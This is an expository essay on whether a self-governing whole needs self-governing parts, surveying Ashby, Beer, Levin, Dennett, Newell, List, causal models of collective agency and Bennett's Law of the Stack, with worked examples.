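Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, offers a different reason to expect autonomy in the parts. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) asks what a regulator needs in order to keep something steady, such as body temperature or a cyclist's balance. A good regulator stops disturbances from showing up in whatever it keeps steady. If a water bath works well, nobody can tell from its temperature record whether somebody put a cold object in it.

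Ashby presents regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the row and responds by picking a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always picks the same column will get a different outcome for every disturbance. *Variety* is the number of different disturbances, responses or outcomes.

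One of Ashby's tables has nine rows and three columns. Suppose the regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, and gets outcome k in the first row. To get k again in the second row it must use a different column, since no column contains k twice. After three rows it has used all the columns, and the fourth row forces a new outcome. Each outcome can therefore cover at most three rows, and nine rows need at least 9/3 = 3 outcomes. In general:

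number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If V stands for the logarithm of each number, this becomes V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses). Ashby calls it the *law of requisite variety*. It follows from how entries can be arranged in a table, so no invention can violate it.

Suppose a greenhouse has two chambers. Every hour, the weather leaves each chamber one degree too cold, just right or one degree too warm, independently of the other, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 joint disturbances. A central controller with only three responses can at best limit the possible outcomes to three. It could do this by warming the first chamber by a degree, cooling it by a degree or leaving it alone, as needed. The first chamber would then always be at the right temperature, and the second would stay as the weather left it.

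A controller may also do worse than the best result the law allows. If its three responses warm or cool both chambers by the same amount, it cannot change the difference between their temperatures. That difference has five possible values, from −2 to +2, so there will be at least five outcomes.

Suppose the owner replaces the controller with two thermostats, one per chamber, and each thermostat has three responses. Each thermostat faces only three disturbances and can cancel them all, so the only outcome is that both chambers are at the right temperature.

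The two thermostats have nine responses between them, because each setting of one can go with each setting of the other. A central controller with the same nine responses does equally well, so the example does not prove that control has to be local.

| Arrangement | Joint responses | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Central controller with three responses | 3 | 3 |
| Two thermostats with three responses each | 9 | 1 |
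| Central controller with nine responses | 9 | 1 |

The thermostats outperform the first controller because they have more variety, not because they are local. The law applies equally to one large regulator and many small ones. Ashby points out that a disturbance may have any number of components, so the game already covers a regulator that faces several disturbances at once.

Limits on communication can make local control necessary. Ashby shows that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers send him reports, each transmitting 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million that the enemy can generate. The general can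 dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. He therefore can't have complete control, however skilled he is. Officers who can see the enemy can act without first sending everything they see to headquarters.

How much these limits matter depends on the case. A single controller with an ordinary cable and a cheap chip could manage a greenhouse with ten chambers, even though there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible joint disturbances. Reporting the state of one chamber takes only about 1.6 bits, so ten chambers need about 16 bits an hour. The controller can also work out each chamber's response separately, without a table of 59,049 rows.

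Local control can even be worse. If the chambers share a thin wall, heat from one leaks into the other. On a cold morning both thermostats turn on the heat without adjusting for the leaked heat, and both chambers end up too warm. A controller that takes readings from both chambers can correct for the leak.

Some stability comes from passive buffering rather than control, so a stable whole may owe part of its stability to passive parts. Ashby gives the example of a tortoise's shell, which reduces bites and blows to almost nothing before they reach the animal. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short web article, includes this buffering as a constant K and gives the minimum variety of outcomes as V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K.

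Even if local control works better, the parts need not be autonomous. Each greenhouse thermostat changes its setting only in response to the temperature, so at a level of description where the temperature is an input, the thermostat is only interactive. The law, together with limits on communication or computation, can justify *delegation of control* (leaving decisions to the parts), but a part can make those decisions by following a fixed rule.

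### Viable systems inside viable systems

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied Ashby's law to organisations and made the much stronger claim that "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, calls a system *viable* if it is capable of independent existence. In this model, every viable system has five subsystems. System One consists of the units that produce the whole, such as a firm's plants. System Two prevents conflicts between these units over resources, Three runs current operations, Four looks ahead, and Five determines the organisation's identity and purpose. Each unit of System One must itself be a viable system with its own five subsystems.

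This view is a downward requirement of the "next level" kind, applied to parts. Beer traces it to 1947–48, when he ran an army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers and thought he saw the same patterns in the whole unit as in its members. He developed the idea in the steel industry, where he found a possible explanation in Ashby's law. A market produces more variety than a firm's managers can match, so they must reduce the variety that reaches them or amplify their own. Letting each plant deal with its own customers helps with both.

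Beer and other consultants applied the model to bakeries, railways, insurers and, from 1971 to 1973, the economy of Chile under Salvador Allende. Richard Foss mapped it onto a cell, an annual plant and a honeybee colony. Beer accepts that nobody can prove such a model and that the test is whether it could be shown false. But he also holds that the boundaries of a viable system are arbitrary. An analyst who finds no viable part inside an organisation can therefore redraw the boundaries and look again, which makes the central claim very difficult to refute.

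The view also doesn't follow from Ashby's law. A thermostat supplies variety without planning ahead or having an identity. The law may give a firm a reason to let its plants handle local problems, but not to make each plant able to survive on its own. A car factory can run well with a paint shop that would go bankrupt within weeks if it had to find its own customers.

Beer also wanted some control over the parts, and he says that autonomy in the model does not mean "zero interference". nLab's *Stafford Beer* (2023) gives the rule as maximum autonomy in the parts, "short of threatening the integrity of the whole". Beer warns that if a firm buys a subsidiary and leaves it all its variety, the subsidiary may take over the firm. Moreno and colleagues also expect a whole to restrain its parts, but they see increasing restraint as part of how complex animals evolved, whereas Beer wants only as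 much as cohesion requires.

### Cells that find another way

The biologist Michael Levin attributes competence to many levels of the body. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) treats agency as a matter of degree, to be investigated by experiment in any material where it may occur. In *Collective intelligence* (2024), McMillen and Levin call living things a *multiscale competency architecture*, in which molecules, cells, tissues, organs, organisms and swarms each solve their own kinds of problems. A higher level changes the conditions in which its parts work, then relies on them to work out what to do without step-by-step direction.

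The claim that cells solve problems is meant literally here, because it can be tested. Levin and Resnik (*Mind Everywhere*, 2026) follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. Newt cells, for instance, can build a kidney tubule either by communicating or by bending their internal skeletons. Newts with extra sets of chromosomes have abnormally large cells but still develop bodies of the correct size and shape.

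When flatworms called planaria are put in a barium solution, their heads degenerate, because barium blocks an exchange of potassium that their cells need. They then grow new heads that tolerate barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. The problem was new to the worms, so they are unlikely to have inherited a ready-made response to it.

Levin and Resnik also argue from the effort that an experimenter saves. In one experiment, a treatment applied during the first 24 hours set off a year and a half of leg regrowth in a vertebrate, and nobody had to direct the individual cells. Levin and Resnik propose the ratio of effort to result as a sign that an experimenter has found the right level at which to deal with a system.

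A large result from a small effort is not enough to show competence, since one push can also topple a mile of dominoes. But removing a domino stops the row, whereas the newt's cells find another way to make a tubule when something goes wrong. Levin and Resnik therefore say that only experiments that disturb a system can establish its competence, and that complex or unpredictable behaviour is not evidence of it.

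These experiments are good evidence that animals have competent parts, but they do not show that every agent must have them. Levin and Resnik say that agents always consist of parts, and that a collection counts as an agent to the extent that its parts work together towards goals different from their own. They do not require the parts to be agents, and one of their examples suggests that the parts need not be. They count a household thermostat as a very simple agent, though neither its spring nor its switch can pursue a goal on its own.

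Competent parts help a whole adapt to more situations. A planarian, for example, doesn't need a stored plan for surviving barium if its cells can find one. Michael Timothy Bennett has proved a theorem on the separate question of whether a whole could adapt as widely without such parts.

### Where the series stops

If autonomy at every level requires autonomy at the level below, the result is a regress in which either the most basic level is autonomous too or the series of autonomous levels never ends. A body has a finite number of particles, so its smallest particles would have to govern themselves. If there were instead an endless series of more detailed descriptions, each level's autonomy would depend on the next, and no level would explain how any autonomy arose. Many philosophers conclude that a capacity must ultimately be explained by parts that lack it. Anyone who defends the requirement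 therefore has to say where it stops applying and why it stops there.

Moreno and colleagues avoid the regress because they never required the parts to be autonomous. Their series ends at the smallest system that both makes itself and acts on its surroundings. After a small puff of air, a candle flame's temperature rises and the upward flow of air returns, but they consider this a mere reaction, so the flame doesn't qualify. They cite Howard Pattee, who holds that a system acts only if it can select among alternatives. A tree that springs back after a gust is following physical laws, and nothing in the tree could have made it move differently. An autonomous system, by contrast, has internal constraints that direct its processes into one of several possible courses.

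Cummins also works with organisational closure but draws the line elsewhere. He calls tornadoes and flames "merely" autonomous and reserves the word "agency" for something more. He adds that autonomous organisation isn't fixed at one level, and extends the approach to riots and Mexican waves.

Beer accepts the regress. His series runs down to cells and molecules and up to the planet and the universe, and continues to infinity in both directions. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because a molecule has no subsystem for planning or for deciding what it is. In his glossary, Beer states the theorem more carefully, as holding "in a recursive organizational structure". This avoids the absurdity, but the theorem then describes one type of organisation, and somebody has to show that a particular agent is of that type. *the viable system model and multi scale agency*, a forum post, continues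 the series down to sub-agents in a person's mind on the ground that nothing prevents it. This is a reason to look for sub-agents, but it doesn't show that they exist.

Levin and Resnik attribute intelligence only to systems with persistence and plasticity, meaning those that can keep working towards a goal despite difficulties and reach it from different starting points. By this test a thermostat has a little intelligence and a lump of granite has none, so they reject panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind.

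Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, agree that goals have a place in biology but doubt that they occur at every level in between. In their thought experiment, we move something from its place to a random spot elsewhere in its normal environment. If it would maintain itself and reproduce there, it is a candidate for having goals.

A gene moved to a random place in the nucleus would generally not be copied, so it fails the test. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that carry instructions for copying themselves, pass, as do many cells. A piece of tissue usually dies unless a surgeon connects it to a blood supply, and most organs need even more careful reconnection. Whole organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, such as the honeybee hives that beekeepers routinely move.

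The series therefore has gaps. An animal passes, its organs fail, and many of its cells pass. If self-maintenance is what matters, the "next level" version of the downward requirement is false of an animal whose next level down is its organs. The "some level" version still holds for the animal because many of its cells pass, but most cells have nothing below them that passes except, perhaps, a few retrotransposons, and these have no self-sustaining parts. Bourrat and Barron warn against crediting a part with a property that belongs only to the whole. A heart is *for* pumping blood, and saying so is useful, but that doesn't make the heart a candidate for having goals.

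Their test has limits, which they partly acknowledge. The result depends on which environment counts as normal, and they know of no general way to choose one. The test also measures something different from Levin and Resnik's. The newt's kidney tissue can reach the same shape by different routes while it is in the newt, even if it would die anywhere else, so a tissue may be competent without being self-sustaining. Such a tissue can pursue its own goal only while the rest of the animal keeps it alive, so the part's competence depends on the whole as well as the other way round.

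## The view that autonomy can arise from parts that have none

If every self-governing system needs self-governing parts, the result is a regress, and philosophers of mind have long known a similar one. If a little man in the brain, a *homunculus*, does a person's seeing and deciding, then his abilities need explaining too. In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) restates his answer from *Brainstorms* (1978), which is to replace the little man with a committee of less clever ones.

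A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English begins by dividing the work among subsystems that remember, evaluate and supervise. These still sound like small people, so the programmer divides each into simpler parts until the remaining ones only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers. The explanation can stop there because a machine can do these things without understanding English. On this view, explaining a capacity requires breaking it down into parts that lack it, and the same should hold for autonomy.

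The decomposition argument shows that parts without the capacity must appear at some level, but not that they must appear at the next level down. It therefore contradicts any downward requirement that applies to each autonomous level in turn, because such a requirement would make even the most basic level autonomous. It is compatible with a requirement that applies only to the whole agent. Sober questions whether anything rules out clever parts in advance, and the decomposition argument does not rule them out. An explanation can include a clever part as long as it goes on to explain that part.

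Dennett has since lowered the level at which he thinks the parts have no motives. In *Brainstorms* he treated neurons as simple functionaries, like the adders in a computer, but he now thinks he stopped "at least one step too early". A computer distributes electricity evenly and no circuit risks going without power, whereas neurons, on his newer view, compete for energy, raw materials and influence in their networks. *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) quotes a 2017 version of this view in which the parts without motives are the proteins and microtubules inside neurons.

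Gessell and De Brigard argue that this change is a problem for the whole method. An explanation that starts from the person is supposed to need less talk of goals at each step down, with none left at the neurons. But neurons may be best described as having goals, so an explanation that starts from them may never connect with the one that starts from the person. Autonomy could then disappear at one level and return at a lower one, much as Bourrat and Barron found self-maintenance in animals and cells but not in most organs. The problem concerns brains more than computers, because Dennett still regards the adders in a computer as ordinary machinery.

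### Goals above, symbols below

*The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) describes a computer in which goals appear only at the top level. In Newell's account, each level has its own material, components, rules for combining components and laws of behaviour. Circuits work with voltages, logic works with bits, and programs work with symbolic expressions, at what Newell calls the *symbol level*. Engineers can define each level without mentioning the others and can also build it from the level below.

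Newell proposed a further level above the program, the *knowledge level*, at which the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a set of possible actions. Its law of behaviour is the *principle of rationality*: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. This level has no rules for building complex agents out of simpler ones. In the program below, the agent's knowledge corresponds to a data structure together with everything the program's processes could derive from it. The principle of rationality corresponds to the whole process of solving problems, so no single component holds the knowledge or follows the principle.

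Newell insists that computer levels are more than points of view. An engineer can't take an arbitrary electronic circuit and find a logic-level description of it, so having one is a fact about the circuit. But he also calls the knowledge level "radically incomplete" and illustrates this with Frank Stockton's story of a princess whose lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is her rival, whom he would have to marry. The princess knows which is which and signals to him which door to open. A complete list of what she knows and wants doesn't reveal which door she chose, because her goals conflict. Any further prediction has to come from the level below.

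A knowledge-level description also leaves out most of what the system does by itself. Newell treats an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it knows. A program that spends all night deriving a theorem from axioms it already has therefore learns nothing at the knowledge level, and it makes no transition there until it acts. At the symbol level, it passes through millions of internal states. If autonomy means internal transition, this program is autonomous only at the symbol level. But only the agent described at the knowledge level pursues goals; its components do not.

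### Open alternatives above a deterministic level

An agent made of machinery may still seem to have no real choice, because the state of the machinery determines what happens next. That would be a problem for anyone who agrees with Pattee that acting means selecting among alternatives. List (2012) argues in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* that the worry comes from confusing what is physically possible with what is possible for an agent.

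Physics is *deterministic* if the history of the world up to any moment allows only one continuation. Concluding from this that an agent can do only one thing requires a "linking assumption" that if only one future is physically possible, then only one action is possible for the agent. List rejects this assumption. Theories of human behaviour describe people by their beliefs, desires and surroundings. This description is coarser than a physical one, and many physical states can realise the same coarse state. The coarse state *supervenes* on the physical one, which means it cannot change unless the physical state changes too.

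A person choosing a drink can serve as an example, with only four fine-grained states:

| Fine state | Next fine state | Coarse state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Undecided |
| 2 | 4 | Undecided |
| 3 | 3 | Has taken tea |
| 4 | 4 | Has taken coffee |

Each fine-grained state has exactly one successor, so the lower level is deterministic. But the coarse state "undecided" includes both state 1, which leads to tea, and state 2, which leads to coffee. At the coarse level, two histories are therefore identical up to the moment of choice and then differ, and List calls both actions *agentially possible*.

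The coarse histories have to match at every earlier time. If state 1 only ever followed a cold morning and state 2 only a warm one, and the coarse description recorded the weather, then the coarse past would already determine the drink. Alternatives can easily vanish in this way, as they do with the timer lamp. Someone who records every hour whether it is lit may see two possible continuations at first, but once the lamp has switched on or off, they can work out everything that follows by counting the hours.

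The formal point is secure, but branching alone is not enough for autonomy. A die also has six open futures if the description leaves out how it is thrown. List therefore adds an argument about explanation. Decision theory and game theory assume that people have more than one option, and adding or removing an option can change what these theories predict even when nobody chooses it. If our best theories of agents can't do without such options, List says, we should take them to be real. Whether the theories can do without them depends on how science turns out, and List accepts that a deterministic psychology would remove the alternatives even though a deterministic physics does not.

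List also considers the objection that an undetermined choice would be a fluke. If Martin Luther's state of mind allowed him either to stand by his criticism of the Church or to renounce it, it is unclear why the choice counts as his. A partial answer is that a person's preferences can make one option very likely without making the others impossible. But in the drinks example, the choice of tea ultimately depends on the difference between states 1 and 2, which is not part of the drinker's psychology.

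Critics try to restore the link between the levels. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) starts from assumptions List is committed to and builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism does leave the agent without alternatives. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* offers an "atomic slit case", meant to show that physical detail bears on what an agent can do. List's defence draws on the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always means "can in view of something". The drinker can have coffee in view of her tastes and the contents of the cupboard, but she can't in view of fine state 1. Both statements are true, which brings List close to the relative view, except that he thinks questions about agents are already questions at one particular level.

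### When a causal model contains an agent

List's argument starts from a coarse description that already contains an agent. In *Formulating Reductive Agency in Causal Models*, johnswentworth (2020) asks how such a description could come from a lower level with no agents in it. In an ordinary causal model, arrows run from causes to effects, but an agent's choice also depends on the model itself, because the agent would act differently if the world worked differently. johnswentworth proposes connecting the two levels through *causal abstraction*, in which a high-level causal model yields the same predictions as a detailed one for both observations and interventions.

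A simple detector shows part of how autonomy could arise from parts that have none. Several instruments measure the same quantity with small errors, and a lamp lights up if one reading is far from the rest. The lamp stays dark in normal use but usually lights up if somebody sets a reading by hand. It responds to whether the causal link between the quantity and each instrument is intact, although the detector consists of ordinary causes and effects. The detector is not yet an agent, johnswentworth notes, because nothing in it acts back on the model it responds to.

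*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives exact definitions. Its models contain *object variables*, which record what happens, such as the road a courier takes. They also contain *mechanism variables*, which record the rules that determine what happens, such as the courier's policy for choosing roads or the schedule of tolls. A *context* is a setting of all the mechanisms except the one under study. The courier's policy counts as an agent relative to a *utility*, which is a numerical score, if in every context it is a policy that someone rationally pursuing that utility could adopt. Usually this means a *best response*, the policy with the highest expected utility in that context.

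The definition is behavioural, since it does not mention beliefs or any other inner state. It is also very broad. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy is a best response, so even a signpost that always points left is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one that responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts. The courier qualifies because it changes roads when the tolls change. A thermostat doesn't qualify if it follows the same rule no matter how someone alters the room or the heater, because its response to temperature is part of that rule. Non-trivial agency is therefore closer to adaptability than to autonomy as internal transition.

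To connect two levels, Jørgensen and colleagues translate low-level values into high-level values, and low-level changes of mechanism into high-level ones. The high-level model is an abstraction if it correctly predicts the translated outcomes after every change that has a translation. The abstraction is *strong* if low-level changes can also produce every possible setting of the high-level mechanisms. A group is a collective agent if such a high-level model has a single agent in place of the group.

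### A learner with a goal that neither part has

Their main example is an actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning. The *actor* chooses an action, which leads to a new state and then perhaps a reward. The *critic* predicts the reward for each action. The actor tries to maximise the critic's prediction, and the critic tries to make its prediction accurate, so neither tries to maximise the reward itself.

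Suppose there are two actions and two states, both numbered 0 and 1. If action a leads to state 1 with probability s_a, and the chances of a reward in states 0 and 1 are r₀ and r₁, an accurate critic gives the action the score

Q(a) = (1 − s_a) × r₀ + s_a × r₁

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3 and action 1 leads there with probability 0.6, and let r₀ = 0.2 and r₁ = 0.9. The scores are 0.41 for action 0 and 0.62 for action 1, so the actor takes action 1. Swapping the two reward chances changes the scores to 0.69 and 0.48, and the actor switches to action 0. In both cases it takes the action with the higher expected reward.

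Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a high-level model without the critic, in which one agent simply maximises reward, is always a strong abstraction of their model with two agents. This explains how the learner as a whole can clearly have a reason to influence the state when neither part, considered separately, seems to have one. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested treating the pair as one agent, but gave no argument that this was legitimate.

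The high-level model leaves out the critic, so it cannot represent tampering with the critic. If someone reversed the critic's scores, the learner would avoid reward, and the high-level model would not predict this. The actor and the critic are also both agents by the same definition, so the example shows that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has, but not that agency can arise from parts that have none.

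A shared goal is also not enough to make two agents into one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if both choose 0, both receive 2 if both choose 1, and otherwise they get nothing. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so the pair can get stuck there. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The pair therefore doesn't form a collective best-response agent, but it would if each agent correctly assumed, when choosing, that the other would adapt.

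### Countries made of voters

Jørgensen and colleagues used a simulation to test how well a country can stand in for its citizens. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefited from pollution at home, up to a point, but was harmed by the world total. The researchers lowered individual citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium. They then modelled each country as one agent with a utility of the same form as a citizen's, and trained a neural network to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any change.

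| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the country model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country adopts the level with the greatest total utility. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as a single citizen's utility, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew beforehand that an exact abstraction existed. The 95.0% therefore mainly measures how well the network learned that abstraction. They had no such guarantee for median voting, so the 88.6% is better evidence that a country can behave like one agent.

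Under random dictatorship, a citizen drawn by lot sets each country's level. The poor result is partly due to the choice of observables, because the network received the changes in everybody's preferences but not the name of the citizen drawn. With that name, each country would again have an exact utility, that of the dictator. A country under this rule is therefore hard to predict as an agent unless the level of description is slightly finer, which makes it easy.

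### What fixed parts rule out

Both examples build agents out of agents. For parts that are not agents, Jørgensen and colleagues prove a negative result, their Proposition 16. It concerns a strong abstraction and one decision in the high-level model, and it has two conditions:

- The translation preserves every difference among the decision's inputs, so that no two low-level values become the same high-level value.
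- Each low-level mechanism that makes up the decision is *independent*, meaning that its rule is the same in every context.

Under these conditions the decision is not a non-trivial agent. Because the abstraction is strong, some low-level intervention produces each high-level context. By the second condition, the parts follow the same rules in every context, so a given low-level input leads to a given output with the same probability. By the first condition, each high-level input stands for only one low-level input, so these probabilities stay the same after translation. The high-level behaviour is therefore the same in every context, but non-trivial agency requires it to differ between at least two.

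A gate that opens for staff and never for visitors shows why the first condition matters. Suppose nine in ten arrivals are staff on weekdays and one in ten at weekends. In a high-level model that records only that somebody arrived, the gate opens for 90% of arrivals on weekdays and 10% at weekends. It appears to have changed its policy, although its rule is fixed.

The proof also needs an assumption that the two conditions omit. Suppose the actor in the actor-critic learner follows a fixed rule, which is to take whichever action the critic scores higher, and the scores are ordinary inputs. The actor's mechanism is then independent. If the high-level model leaves out the critic, the action still changes with the rewards, and the learner is a non-trivial agent. To exclude this case, the high-level model must keep everything that the parts of the decision depend on.

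With that assumption added, the converse also holds. If a non-trivial agent appears at the high level and the translation preserves all differences among its inputs, at least one of the mechanisms that make up its decision must change its rule with the context. The learner with the fixed actor falls outside the assumption. It still has a lower-level mechanism that responds to context, but that mechanism belongs to the critic.

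This is a weak downward requirement, because the parts must be responsive but need not have goals. Under the literal definition, a responsive part may even count as a non-trivial agent, since a constant utility makes any response rational. Such an agent prefers no outcome to another, however, and Jørgensen and colleagues accept that describing something in this way predicts nothing of substance. The result imposes no requirement for autonomy as internal transition, because their models describe rules that have settled into equilibrium and do not follow a system from one state to the next. As one practical use, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help rule out collusion in teams of language-model agents.

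### Causation between levels

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, think that behavioural definitions leave out the main thing, because treating a system as if it had goals may predict what it does without identifying what starts its actions. They reject statistical arguments for higher-level causes, including those based on integrated information, for the same reason. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing goals, switching between them, generating them, and *agent determinism*, in which laws at the agent's own level help determine what happens below. Their model aims at the last.

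They begin with the reason why many philosophers think it impossible. Let x be the detailed state of a system, and let X = b(x) be a higher-level state that supervenes on it. Suppose the next detailed state seems to depend on both:

x(t + 1) = p(x(t), X(t))

Since X(t) is b(x(t)), one can substitute b(x(t)) for it and get a rule that mentions only x(t). Ohmura and colleagues conclude that the higher-level X in such a system is an *epiphenomenon*, something that accompanies the detailed events without causing any of them.

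Their *dual-laws model* avoids this by adding something that does not supervene on x. The higher level contains several functions, each determined by detailed states such as the strengths of neural connections. A sequence of indices, which changes according to its own law, specifies an equation between these functions, and the lower level adjusts until the equation holds.

In a very small version, function X adds x to a number and function Y multiplies it by y, with x = 2 and y = 3. The sequence is first "XY = YX", meaning that the order of the two operations should not matter. Starting from 1, multiplying first gives 5 and adding first gives 9, so there is an error of 4. The lower level reduces y to 1, both orders then give 3, and the system stops changing. The sequence then changes to "X = Y". From 1, X gives 3 and Y gives 1, so there is a new error and the lower level starts changing again.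 For Ohmura and colleagues, this is how an action starts. They identify the law that changes the sequence with the agent's "I", and the new equation's effect on the lower level with the causal power of a desire or belief.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that causation of this kind is impossible. Ohmura and colleagues answer that Kim confuses the claim that every physical event has a physical cause with the claim that every event at a given level has its cause at that same level. They say the first can be true without the second.

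But the objection that such causation is redundant still applies in another form. Ohmura and colleagues intend their model to be physically possible, so some physical part of the system must store the sequence and update it. If c stands for the contents of that store, a description that includes x, c and any other variables that affect them has a single law for all of them. The sequence is independent of x but not of the lower level once that level includes the store. Similarly, nobody could predict from a room's temperature alone when a heating controller with a weekly programme will change its target, yet the change requires only one component to act on another. Ohmura and colleagues would point out that their targets are relations between functions, not fixed quantities, but that difference does not affect the substitution.

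If the store updates the sequence without outside input, it makes internal transitions in the most detailed description of the system. The model then has an autonomous part at a lower level, so it fits the "some level" version of the downward requirement better than the view that autonomy can arise from parts that have none.

Redundancy is less of a problem for the accounts of Newell and of Jørgensen and colleagues, because neither needs the higher level to add a cause. The high-level model of the actor-critic learner describes the same events with fewer variables. The actor's and critic's calculations account for every step, but it is still correct to say that the learner took action 1 because it brought more reward, since swapping the rewards would have changed what the learner did.

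## Whether adaptation at a high level depends on adaptation below

Jørgensen and colleagues' result about fixed parts requires only one lower-level part that changes its rule with the context. *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) claims that the level below limits how adaptable a level can be. Defenders of the downward requirement could use such a result, since it seems to rule out a highly adaptable whole on top of a rigid mechanism. People who think that autonomy can arise from non-autonomous parts have no reason to expect such a limit.

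Bennett uses "intelligence" to mean efficient adaptation, which is learning from few examples and with little energy. A typical AI model runs on a software library, which runs on a programming platform, which runs on a graphics processor. Engineers fix the lower layers in advance, and only the top ones learn. In an animal, the whole body adapts and so do its cells and organs, and Bennett thinks this is why animals learn more efficiently.

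Bennett calls moving adaptive control down the stack *delegation*, as opposed to *distribution*, which only spreads the work. A job that runs on fifty graphics processors is distributed, but a processor removed from the machine doesn't pursue any goal on its own. In a swarm of drones that each negotiate with their neighbours, control is delegated, and the swarm survives the loss of any one drone. Bennett also describes Nordbat 2, a peacekeeping force in Bosnia in the early 1990s whose units could depart from convention to suit local conditions. These examples are meant to build intuition, and the argument rests on a theorem.

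### Weak and strong policies

A room with a heater and a window can illustrate the several definitions the theorem needs. The heater is on or off and the window is open or shut, so the room has four *states*. Bennett uses *program* in an unusual sense, to mean a set of states, which amounts to a condition that some states meet. A *vocabulary* is the finite set of such conditions that a given body can sense or bring about. Suppose the vocabulary here is "on", "off", "open" and "shut", each of which holds in two of the four states.

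A *statement* is any set of conditions that can hold together. There are nine: the four single conditions, the four pairs such as "on and shut", and the empty statement, which rules nothing out. A *completion* of a statement contains all of its conditions and perhaps more. The completions of "on" are "on" itself, "on and shut" and "on and open". Bennett calls the set of completions the *extension* of a statement, and the number of them its *weakness*. A weak statement commits the system to little. "On" has weakness 3, "on and shut" has weakness 1, and the empty statement has weakness 9.

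A *policy* is also a statement, and it filters what the system may do. A *task* lists some inputs and the correct outputs for them. Suppose the room should be heated when the window is closed, so the only input is "shut" and the only correct output is "on and shut". The input has three completions: "shut", "on and shut" and "off and shut". A policy is correct if it permits exactly the correct outputs among these. The policies "on" and "on and shut" are correct. The other seven statements fail because they permit an incorrect output or permit nothing.

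The *utility* of a task is the weakness of its weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs. Here that is 3 − 1 = 2. Bennett interprets utility as adaptability, and a new input to the room, "open", shows why. The policy "on" still allows an output, "on and open", but the policy "on and shut" allows none. If "on and open" is correct, a system that chose the weaker policy, "on", has learned the larger task from a single example.

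If the heater should be off when the window is open, as is sensible, no policy in this vocabulary is correct for both inputs. A policy that allows both "on and shut" and "off and open" can contain only conditions they share, and they share none. The only policy that allows both is therefore the empty statement, which also permits every other answer. To learn the sensible rule, the system would need a different vocabulary, such as one with the condition "the heater is on exactly when the window is shut". How well a system can adapt therefore depends both on what its layer can express and on how cleverly it chooses.

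### How one layer limits the next

In Bennett's stack, the policy at each layer sets the vocabulary of the layer above. Each completion of the lower policy becomes one condition in the upper vocabulary. If the lower policy is "on", the upper layer gets three conditions: the heater is on, it is on with the window shut, and it is on with the window open. If the lower policy is "on and shut", the upper layer gets one condition.

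The version of the paper from February 2026 states the result, the *Law of the Stack*, as an upper limit. If w is the weakness of the lower policy, then for any task above that has a correct policy

utility above + number of correct outputs above ≤ 2ʷ

The proof is a counting argument. The left-hand side is, by definition, the weakness of the weakest correct policy at the upper level, which cannot exceed the number of statements in the upper language. A vocabulary of n conditions allows at most 2ⁿ statements, because each condition is either in a statement or not. Each upper condition comes from a completion of the lower policy, so n is at most w.

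| Lower policy | Weakness w | Conditions above | Statements above | Limit 2ʷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On and shut" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "On" | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Empty statement | 9 | 9 | 50 | 512 |

The first two policies are both correct for the heating task, but they leave very different amounts for the layer above. Among upper tasks with at least one correct output, the greatest possible utility is 2 − 1 = 1 over "on and shut", and 6 − 1 = 5 over "on". (The empty statement isn't correct for the heating task and is in the table for comparison.)

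Bennett concludes that greater utility above requires a weaker policy below. That is true once the upper layer has reached its limit, but before then its utility can increase without one. For example, the policies "on" and "shut" are equally weak. With "shut" below, the upper layer can tell whether the heater is on but has no condition for an open window. It has that condition with "on" below. If the upper layer's task depends on whether the window is open, replacing "shut" with "on" makes the task possible without weakening the lower policy.

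The count also overstates the growth in options, because most of that growth comes from different statements that mean the same thing. Over "on", the upper language has six statements but only four different truth conditions. For example, "on with the window shut" and "on, and on with the window shut" are both true when the window is shut and both false when it is open. Over the empty statement, the fifty statements have only nine different truth conditions.

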